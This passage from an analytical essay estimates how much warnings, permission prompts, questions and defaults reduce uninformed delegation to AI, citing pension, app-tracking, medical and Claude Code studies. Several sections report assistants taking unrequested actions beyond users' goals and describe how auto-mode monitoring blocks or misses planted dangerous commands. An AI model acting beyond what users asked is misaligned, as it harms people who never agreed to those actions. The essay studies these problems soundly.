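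Forcing people to choose also takes up their time, perhaps at a bad moment, and they may not know enough to choose well. Carroll and colleagues conclude that required choices work best when people tend to procrastinate and want very different things, while poor financial knowledge is a reason to use a default instead. Both conditions may apply to someone choosing how much freedom to give an AI agent, since she may want a different setting from her colleagues but have little idea which one would suit her.

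### Why the effect on savings was smaller

People can be enrolled in a pension and still save little in it. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, compared about 62,000 employees at nine companies who joined in the year after a new automatic policy began with about 56,000 who joined in the year before. The policies raised saving by an average of 2.6% of income when estimated from first-year contributions, as in early studies, but by only 0.6% in the long run.

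One reason is that employees who had to sign up themselves gradually caught up. At one firm described in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, participation without automatic enrolment rose from about 25% in the first month to 80% after 20 months. People also changed jobs, often before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and cashed out 42% of their account balances when they left.

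Some of the companies also raised contributions automatically each year unless the employee objected. This works like a standing permission, since an employee who does nothing allows a series of later increases. An earlier study had put acceptance at about 85%, but most of its data ended before the first increase was due. When the increases came due at 21 companies, only 43% of employees accepted the first, 36% the second and 29% the third. In a larger set of plans run by the investment company Vanguard, acceptance stayed at or slightly above 60%.

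So people may leave a standing permission in place until it takes effect, then withdraw it. A count of users who leave "pay without asking" switched on could likewise overstate how many will accept the payments. But an employee can see the increase on her payslip, while someone whose assistant renews a subscription may not notice for months.

### What Apple's tracking question measures

Many phone apps collect data that lets advertisers track a person across different companies' apps. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission first, and the user can tap "Allow" or "Ask App Not to Track". Before that, tracking was on unless the user turned it off.

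Most people seem to refuse tracking, but estimates differ widely. IAPP's *Apple gets 4% US opt-in rate under ATT* reports that the analytics company Flurry found 4% of US users and 12% of users worldwide allowed tracking in the early months. IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall* reports that another company, Adjust, later found a rate of 25%, up from 16% in May 2021.

The differences come partly from who gets counted. If a user refuses tracking for all apps at once in the phone's settings, each app records a refusal even if it has never asked her, as AdExchanger's *ATT opt-in rates* explains. Flurry's *App Tracking Transparency Opt-In Rate* also describes users who can't allow tracking, such as children whose accounts Apple restricts, and users whom no app has asked yet. Apps can't track either group, though no one in them has refused tracking.

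The wording of a permission request also affects how many people agree. When Apple asks to personalise advertising in its own apps, it words the question differently from the version it requires other companies to use. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 11,000 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom to see one of the two versions. The version required of other companies reduced agreement by 12.4 percentage points. This was a survey, so people may respond differently on their own phones.

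Apps can also show their own pages before or after Apple's question. In *Ask App Not to Track*, DeGiulio, Lee and Birrell examined how the 200 most popular free iPhone apps presented the request and how this affected users' privacy.

Apple changed the default when it introduced the question. *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* sets out to compare how many users apps could track under the old and new rules in 19 countries. Such a comparison can measure the combined effect of the two changes, but not how many users had been unaware of tracking and would have objected to it.

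Suppose three people are asked whether a weather app may track them, and all three refuse. The first didn't know that apps did this until he read the question. The second had known for years but had never found the setting. The third thinks "track" means that someone will follow her around town, so she has formed a false belief from the question. All three count as refusals, but only the first person was uninformed and changed his choice because of what he learned from the question.

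People who refuse tracking also lose almost nothing, because the weather app still shows the forecast. But people who refuse to let an assistant find them a phone contract have to find one themselves. The refusal rate for tracking is therefore likely to be much higher than the reversal rate for delegation to AI, even among people who dislike both equally.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Researchers have tried to make people think harder when they use AI advice, through designs they call cognitive forcing. The idea comes from fields like medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to go through a checklist or rule out another illness before settling on a diagnosis.

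Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to a task about food. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, lower-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but in a quarter of the meals it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. All three designs give people a chance to form their own view and compare the suggestion with it.

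Among people shown the AI's advice immediately, 64% followed it when it picked the wrong ingredient to replace, compared with 48% in the cognitive forcing groups. Cognitive forcing also raised the share who found the right ingredient on these meals from 8% to 27%, but that was still worse than people working without AI, who found it 49% of the time.

Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient about as often with cognitive forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since cognitive forcing helped them when the AI was wrong, they probably did a little worse with it when the AI was right. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%, which would mean that some of them rejected good advice as well as bad.

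The participants also found the cognitive forcing designs more complex, and they tended to like and trust a design less if they performed better with it when the AI was wrong. Companies that want people to enjoy their products may therefore avoid the designs that work best. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tests cognitive forcing on AI-written plans for writing tasks, warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and worsen performance.

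Participants who enjoy demanding thought improved more on the whole task, which required getting both the ingredient and its replacement right. Such a check may therefore work less often for people who would rather not think about the decision, and they may also be the most inclined to delegate it.

The experiment measured how accurately people answered, not whether they wanted AI to help. Some participants could choose whether to click for advice, but Buçinca and colleagues do not report how often they did. Someone who reads the advice more critically is still using it, so even a large improvement in accuracy would not imply that people delegate less.

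### A warning that changed nothing

ChatGPT displays the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested this notice on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three fictional patients whose symptoms fitted either of two illnesses. They then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the illness they had not chosen, and could change their diagnosis. Half also saw the notice, prominently displayed.

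Students changed 15.3% of their diagnoses without the notice and 15.9% with it. The trial was small, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. The students also rarely deferred to ChatGPT even without the notice, so it had little to prevent. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment deferred to their agent far more often, so a warning might have had more effect on them.

Kıyak and colleagues measured whether students accepted ChatGPT's advice over their own judgment, which is close to handing over a decision. But every student received the advice, so the trial can't show whether the notice would have made students less likely to ask for it.

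A warning can fail at several points. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an experiment on where to place AI disclaimers, draws on models in which people first notice a warning, then understand it, then act on it. In the formula, the catch rate covers noticing and understanding, and the reversal rate covers acting. The medical students presumably already knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes, so they may have learned nothing new from the notice. If so, a larger or brighter notice would not have helped.

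People become less likely to notice a warning as it is repeated, because they get used to it. This may have happened with Claude Code's permission prompts and the attention reminders in cars.

Even a warning that people notice and believe may not change what they do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of trials of warnings, explanations and training, distinguishes between doubting an AI's answer, checking it and relying on it. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026), which covers similar research, notes that a label doesn't prove that users will check an answer before acting on it. A man might doubt a chatbot's answer about his tax return but use it anyway because checking would take all evening.

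Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which explaining a particular AI answer did not help people spot bad advice, and one in which it made them rely on bad advice more. People seemed to take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent, without judging the explanation's quality.

### Teaching people which questions to ask

A lesson about what an AI system does well and badly can influence people before they use it. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tested two such lessons on 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and had no university education. One group watched a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, another saw the same messages as images, and a third saw neither.

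The participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try"). They also took a test of their knowledge of ChatGPT, scored from 0 to 5.

| Average score | No lesson | Images | Animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would ask about a health condition in general | 4.06 | 4.11 | 4.23 |
| Would ask what a blood test measures | 3.84 | 3.92 | 3.96 |
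| Would ask it to interpret a blood test result | 3.26 | 2.80 | 2.62 |
| Would ask for advice about a specific treatment | 2.98 | 2.50 | 2.24 |
| Would ask whether symptoms call for a doctor | 3.13 | 2.76 | 2.39 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT | 3.14 | 3.70 | 4.13 |

Both lessons made people less willing to ask the riskier questions, which depend on a person's own symptoms, results or treatment. Neither lesson affected their willingness to ask the safer ones, so there is no sign that the lessons discouraged useful questions. The trial comes closer than most to measuring a choice to delegate, because people said what they would ask an AI before seeing any answer.

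The knowledge scores resemble a catch rate and the ratings a reversal rate, but both are averages, not fractions of people. The fall in the average from 3.13 to 2.39 could mean that everyone became slightly less keen, or that about a quarter of the participants switched from being likely to ask to being certain they wouldn't. The results suggest that the two rates can rise together, because the animation taught people more than the images did and also reduced their intention to ask by more.

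Intentions are easier to change than behaviour. The participants had just learned which questions were risky, and some may have repeated the lesson without planning to follow it. They also had to view the material for a set time, while someone who saw it on social media could scroll past. A woman who asks ChatGPT whether she should see a doctor may see one whatever it answers, in which case she has asked for advice without handing over the decision.

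Bad advice can still mislead people after much longer training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. Physicians whose version contained deliberate errors reasoned less well about the diagnosis than the others. All of the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course made them more careful or less likely to consult ChatGPT.

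### Paying for correct answers

People may also follow bad advice because they have no stake in being right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in the experiments mentioned earlier, in which 3,132 people received deliberately wrong AI suggestions. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and the AI nearly always got them wrong. In three of the five experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Saying "I don't know" cost nothing.

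The table shows the results of the third study, in which participants were reminded of the payment before every question. The wrong answers are what remains after subtracting the correct answers and the "I don't know" responses.

| Group | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI on request, no payment | 11% | 2% | 87% |
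| AI on request, payment | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Among people who could ask the AI, payment reduced wrong answers from 87% to 76%. People without AI gave far fewer wrong answers, even when unpaid. People with both AI and payment lost about 6 cents a question on average, though they could have avoided any loss by always answering "I don't know".

Payment also made people ask the AI for advice less often. Requests fell from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six, about 14%. In an earlier study that mentioned the payment only once, they fell by about 9%. Asking for advice isn't quite delegating, because participants could ignore the suggestion, but these are among the few figures for what people did when they could choose whether to use an AI's help.

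These participants were uninformed about the most important fact, since nobody told them that the AI was nearly always wrong. Payment gave them a reason to be careful but not this information, so the drop of 9% to 14% doesn't estimate what a good warning would achieve. Someone who learned the AI's true record on these questions might well stop asking it, whatever the payment. The sums were also tiny, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether larger ones would have a greater effect.

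In the last study, the suggestions appeared automatically, like the AI summaries above search results. Without payment, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%, much as it had when people chose to consult the AI. With payment, the share was 7%. Because participants couldn't choose whether to see the advice, the study measures how they answered, not whether they wanted help.

### Questions about what the user wants

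The man who thought his assistant would only list phone contracts might have avoided his mistake if it had asked him, "Shall I show you the offers or sign you up for the best one?" A question like this is easier for him to act on than a general warning, because he doesn't have to work out how the assistant's limits apply to his case and his answer determines what the assistant does next.

No trial seems to have tested whether questions like this change how much people delegate to AI. Researchers could run a fairly simple one by giving people an assistant, asking each person what they expect it to do, and having it put the question to a random half of them before acting. Suppose 40 people in that half expected only a list, 30 of them realise from the question that the assistant can sign contracts, and 24 of those 30 ask for the list. The catch rate would be 75% (30 of 40) and the reversal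 rate 80% (24 of 30).

The researchers would also have to ask people what they expected without revealing the answer, since "Do you know that it can sign contracts?" would inform them. They would also need to repeat the trial over many tasks. A question that works for 75% of people the first time may work for far fewer by the twentieth purchase, once people have learned which button dismisses it.

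## What the cases share, where they differ and what total they support

None of the studies so far measured all three fractions of the formula in the same group of people. The table below shows what researchers did measure, and an empty cell marks a number they did not measure. Two experiments measured only the product of the catch rate and the reversal rate, and the table lists that product in the catch-rate column.

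| Who delegated | Defect measured | Uninformed share | Catch rate | Reversal rate | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of partially automated cars | Misunderstanding | About a third of owners (13% to 46%, depending on the question) | | | Early buyers, with equal numbers for each system |
| Australian Microsoft 365 subscribers | Misunderstanding of the alternatives | | | | Many had Copilot without delegating to it |
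| Developers with coding agents | Inattention | 64% often approve some type of action without close review | | | Volunteers described their own habits |
| Paid testers of Claude Code | Inattention | | 14% (catch × reversal) | | The code was not theirs, and Anthropic gained from a low figure |
| People supervising an everyday assistant | Unawareness of unrequested actions | | 60% (catch × reversal) | | A simulated day with nothing at stake |
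| Analysts with an agent | Failure to consider the alternative | 39% of choices, as a rough proxy | | | Researchers told the agents to favour one option |
| Employees whose agents traded for them | Unawareness of which model they had | | | | Volunteers from an AI company |
| Claude.ai users with personal questions | Potential for distortion, which is not ignorance | | | | An AI model rated transcripts, and nobody asked the users |
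| Parents buying AI for schoolwork | Pressure | | | Close to zero | About half failed a question on the payment and dropped out |

Nearly all these people knew they were using an automated system but did not know something more specific, such as that a cheaper plan existed or what one command would do. A general question about whether they understood and wanted the delegation would therefore have identified few of them as uninformed.

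Many people would also have kept delegating after learning the missing fact, but in a different way. The driver would watch the road with Autopilot on, and the seller would ask for the stronger model. The cases differ most in whether people find out what they missed. A driver may find out within seconds, while the seller of the folding bike would never hear about the higher price.

### Why the percentages have no average

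The shares in the table are fractions of drivers, developers and choices of method, while the other cases count subscribers, commands and conversations. Because these units differ, averaging the figures would not produce a meaningful percentage.

The overall share of delegation that is uninformed depends on how it is counted. Suppose a town has 100 drivers, 33 of whom misjudge their car, and 100 developers, each of whom answers 50 permission prompts, 40 of them without reading them. Averaging the two groups' rates, 33% and 80%, gives about 57%. Counting each driver and each prompt as one delegation makes 4,033 of 5,100 delegations uninformed, or 79%. Counting people who made at least one uninformed delegation gives 133 out of 200, or about 67%.

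Even if the studies used a common unit, they would still set different standards for what counts as uninformed. A driver counts as uninformed if he thinks texting is safe, while a developer does if she approves a command without reading it, even though most commands carry far less risk than texting at the wheel.

### Counting by number, stakes and standing permission

Records of how people use Claude show that the choice of unit matters. Anthropic calls a conversation "automated" if the user gives Claude a whole task with little further input, and "augmented" if the user works on the task with Claude, learns from Claude or has Claude check something. In November 2025, it classed 52% of Claude.ai conversations as augmented and 45% as automated. By February 2026, the augmented share was 53%, according to PPC Land.

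People hand over the whole task in a little under half of these conversations, but the split changes over time. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that the augmented share was 57% in January 2025 and fell to about 47% before recovering in November. Anthropic's *Economic Index* found that the share of conversations in which users delegated complete tasks rose from 27% to 39%. An estimate of total delegation made in autumn 2025 would have been out of date by winter.

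Users may also delegate very few decisions in an automated conversation. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) gives "translate this document" as an example of an automated request, but translations are among the outputs that leave Claude the least to decide, while apps, games and presentations leave it the most. A user who goes back and forth with Claude over an app may hand over more decisions than one who requests a translation and gives no further input.

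Counting by stakes can change the answer a lot. Suppose the man with the phone contract delegates 100 things in a month. He has a dollar at stake in each of 98 of them, and is uninformed about eight of those. The other two, the phone contract and an insurance renewal, are worth $500 each. He misunderstood the contract but understood the renewal. He has also given the assistant two standing permissions, for his email and his bank card, and was mistaken only about the bank card.

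| Counted by | Total | Uninformed | Uninformed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Money at stake | $1,098 | $508 | 46% |
| Standing permission | 2 | 1 | 50% |

Real users may be more careful when more is at stake. The June report matched work conversations to occupations. Users took about one and a half times as many turns when the occupation was better paid, and Claude also wrote more per turn. People therefore seem to stay involved in more valuable work. But a mistake in well-paid work isn't necessarily serious, and someone can take many turns without noticing the most important one.

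Standing permissions vary even more in how much they cover. Companies can build Claude into their own software, and Anthropic found that most of this use is automated. One engineer might write a program that sends Claude 10,000 customer complaints and lets it decide on refunds. That is 10,000 delegations if each decision counts, but only one if each standing permission counts. If she has misunderstood how Claude decides, her mistake applies to all 10,000 decisions. The Decoder reports that Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds at a stretch, but the longest 0.1% of stretches last over 45 minutes.

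The stakes of delegated tasks and the standing permissions given to AI seem more relevant to gradual disempowerment than the number of tasks delegated, since a society could let AI translate every menu and still govern itself. But nearly all the available measurements count people, prompts or conversations.

### Three scenarios

Each scenario below starts with 1,000 people who are about to delegate something to AI and are free to refuse. The inputs come from different groups, so the results show a range of possibilities and are not estimates of AI use as a whole.

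| Scenario | Uninformed share | Catch rate | Reversal rate | Reduction in delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13% | 14% | 10% | 0.13 × 0.14 × 0.10 = 0.2% |
| Middle | 33% | 50% | 25% | 0.33 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 4.1% |
| High | 64% | 75% | 80% | 0.64 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 38% |

In the low scenario, the uninformed share is the fraction of car owners who thought it was safe to watch videos, and the catch rate comes from the paid testers. The reversal rate is an assumption. It is close to the effect of paying people for correct answers, which reduced requests for AI advice by 9% to 14%.

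The middle scenario uses the central estimate for drivers. It assumes that a check catches half of the uninformed and that the reversal rate is 25%, a figure loosely based on one reading of the trial of the animation about health questions.

In the high scenario, the uninformed share is the fraction of developers who often approve some type of action without close review. The two rates, 75% and 80%, multiply to 60%, the result for people supervising an everyday assistant, but the split between them is an assumption. Those people refused individual actions but kept using the assistant. The scenario treats such refusals as refusals to delegate at all, so it overstates the effect of checks.

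In the middle scenario, moving the uninformed share alone from its low to its high value raises the reduction from 1.6% to 8%. Doing the same with the catch rate raises it from 1.2% to 6.2%, and with the reversal rate from 1.7% to 13.2%. Doubling any of the three inputs would double the result, so the reversal rate matters most only because its plausible range is the widest. It is also the input that researchers have measured least.

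### People who cannot refuse

Pressured delegation needs separate treatment because people almost never reverse it, however much they learn. Suppose 6% of the 1,000 delegations are pressured, the same as the share of US workers who said their company required AI. The check can then affect only the other 940, and the middle scenario's reduction falls from 4.1% to 3.9%. If the pressured share were 60%, the share of workers in the ETS report who felt pressure to adopt AI before they were ready, the reduction would be 1.7%. Many of those workers probably could have refused, so 60% is likely too high.

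Sometimes the worker has no delegation to refuse because the firm has already redesigned her job. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. A voluntariness check might cover the manager who plans such a reorganisation, but not the person the company would otherwise have hired.

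### The claim that checks leave the total untouched

This claim holds up fairly well for the number of people who delegate. The low and middle scenarios remove at most about 4%, and some checks companies use today probably remove less. For example, ChatGPT's standard notice had no detectable effect on the medical students.

The claim is wrong about some actions, however. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports an experiment in which 34 people had to approve or refuse each of the assistant's 18 actions. They refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond the day's goals but only 6% of those the goals required. They also distinguished among the unrequested actions. Thirty let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling.

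These people refused much more often than the paid testers, who stopped 14% of dangerous commands, partly because their prompts described each action in plain language, while the testers had to recognise danger in a computer command. Developers often look at only part of such a request. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 32% said they check which file it names and 25% focus on the command or title. Prompts that deserved a refusal were also more common with the everyday assistant. Seven of its 18 did, so people who read them soon found one to refuse, whereas the testers saw a single planted command in a session that might include 50 harmless ones.

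All 34 people still had an assistant at the end of the day, so a count of users would show no effect from the prompts, even though the assistant had done much less unrequested work.

The number of people who delegate can also change if people have to choose instead of being given a default, as in the pension example. So the claim is least plausible for AI features that are on by default.

### The claim that checks would largely solve the problem

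To cut delegation by half, the three fractions would have to multiply to at least 0.5, as they would if each were about 79%. Even if 64% of delegation were uninformed, as in the high scenario, and a check caught all of it, 78% of the uninformed delegators would have to keep the decision for themselves. Nobody has measured a reversal rate close to that for handing over a whole task, and pressured delegation would lower the rate further.

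Good checks also take time. The people who judged all 18 actions spent about 142 seconds on them, or about eight seconds per action. That is manageable for one day's errands, but agents can produce far more than anyone can inspect. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week, or the whole week if the agents wrote twice as much.

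Employees there have built tools to monitor their agents, so software does part of the checking. Automated checks can work well. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, most of which the testers had approved. Among the flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm was also rarer in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Anthropic is reporting on its own product, but the gap on the planted commands is very large.

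If the problem is accidents, software may prevent more of them than asking users questions would. But auto mode doesn't check whether the user is delegating voluntarily, because he learns nothing about what he is handing over. Anyone worried that people are losing the habit of deciding would count the automated approval as another decision made by a machine.

The claim is easier to defend if it treats only uninformed delegation as the problem, rather than all delegation. In the middle scenario, the check halves the number of people who delegate without understanding, from 330 to 165.

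### When adoption feeds on itself

A 4% reduction could matter more than it seems if each person who delegates leads others to do the same. Suppose 100 firms hand a task to AI on their own initiative, and every ten firms that delegate lead eight more to follow. The successive groups of 100, 80, 64 and so on add up to 500 firms.

If a check stops 4% of the firms in every wave, only 96 start, and each later wave is 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.768 times the size of the one before. Total delegation is then 96 / (1 − 0.768), or about 414, which is 17% less than without the check.

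This works only if the check also stops some of the followers. If they follow because they would otherwise lose customers, information won't stop them, and each wave is again 0.8 times the size of the one before. Then 96 firms start and 480 end up delegating, so the reduction is back to 4%. The experiments on parents suggest that pressure often drives followers.

A small reduction could also make a large difference near a tipping point. If 41 of 100 firms would delegate regardless of what the others did, and the other 59 would delegate once 40 firms had, all 100 would delegate without a check. A check that stopped 4% of the 41 would leave about 39, too few to prompt the other 59 to delegate.

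But if better AI makes the first group grow by 10% a year, it will reach 40 within about two months and the rest will follow. In general, a check that removes a fixed fraction of a growing total makes it reach any given level later. If delegation doubled every year, a 4% reduction would set it back by about three weeks, and the high scenario's 38% by about eight months. This growth rate is invented, and slower growth would make the delay longer.

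Whether a delay is worth having depends on what people do with it. If they do nothing, the same firms delegate the same tasks a little later. Three weeks is unlikely to matter, but eight months might be enough for the ten firms in the earlier example to agree on a contract, or for a legislature to pass a law. The contract or law could still restrain the firms after the check's effect had faded.

### Whether people learn from experience

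If people learned what AI systems do by using them, the uninformed share of delegation would fall without any check. Years of driving did not teach many car owners what their cars' systems do. The evidence on chat users is more encouraging. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks and more likely to work through them with Claude. Anthropic had previously suggested that experienced users might automate more.

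The longer-standing users' conversations also succeeded more often, by about 5 percentage points, or 3 to 4 points after adjusting for task type and other differences. Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded. People who tried Claude and gave up are missing from the data, and early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, so the comparison can't show that any individual learned to delegate better.

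In Claude Code, experienced users approve everything automatically more often than less experienced users do. Choosing to delegate either more or less could be well informed. A programmer might learn that her tests catch most of Claude's mistakes, while a writer might learn that its first drafts need work. The amount people delegate is therefore not a reliable sign of how well they understand Claude.

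Asking users doesn't settle whether their delegation is informed. In the June report's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, those who automated the most gave higher estimates of how much of their work AI could do. They may have formed this view by handing over tasks and looking at the results, or they may have held it already and delegated for that reason. They were about as likely as others to say they learn more with AI, but people can lose a skill without noticing.

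People probably learn from experience to correct the mistakes they see. A developer learns something within minutes when a program fails its tests, but an analyst who never hears the case for the other method can use the same agent for years without learning what it left out.

### Whether new defaults leave people anything to choose

The product people use has a large effect on how much they delegate. In the June report, a typical chat that produced a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session with the same kind of output contained a single instruction, even though the requests were similar. The AI also had more freedom in Claude Code when both products ran the same model, so the stronger model can't be the whole explanation. Some people may open Claude Code because they want to delegate more, but others may adopt the habits the product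 encourages.

Defaults can then make these habits permanent. Before auto mode became the default in Claude Code, 62% of users had bypassed the permission prompts at some point or told the agent not to ask again about commands. Each of them had at least clicked something, which new users no longer have to do. In some companies an administrator decides for everyone. Garner Health, a US company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. A count of standing permissions would include this as one decision by one administrator, who may have been very well informed, and would not measure what the employees understood.

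Users might still give better answers when they are asked fewer questions. Auto mode returns to manual approval if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so the remaining prompts appear after the software has found something suspicious. A user who sees two such prompts a week may read them as carefully as the people who supervised the everyday assistant did, because refusing is often the right answer. But the software checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. An agent that recommends measuring yield per hectare does none of these, so the analyst would get no prompt.
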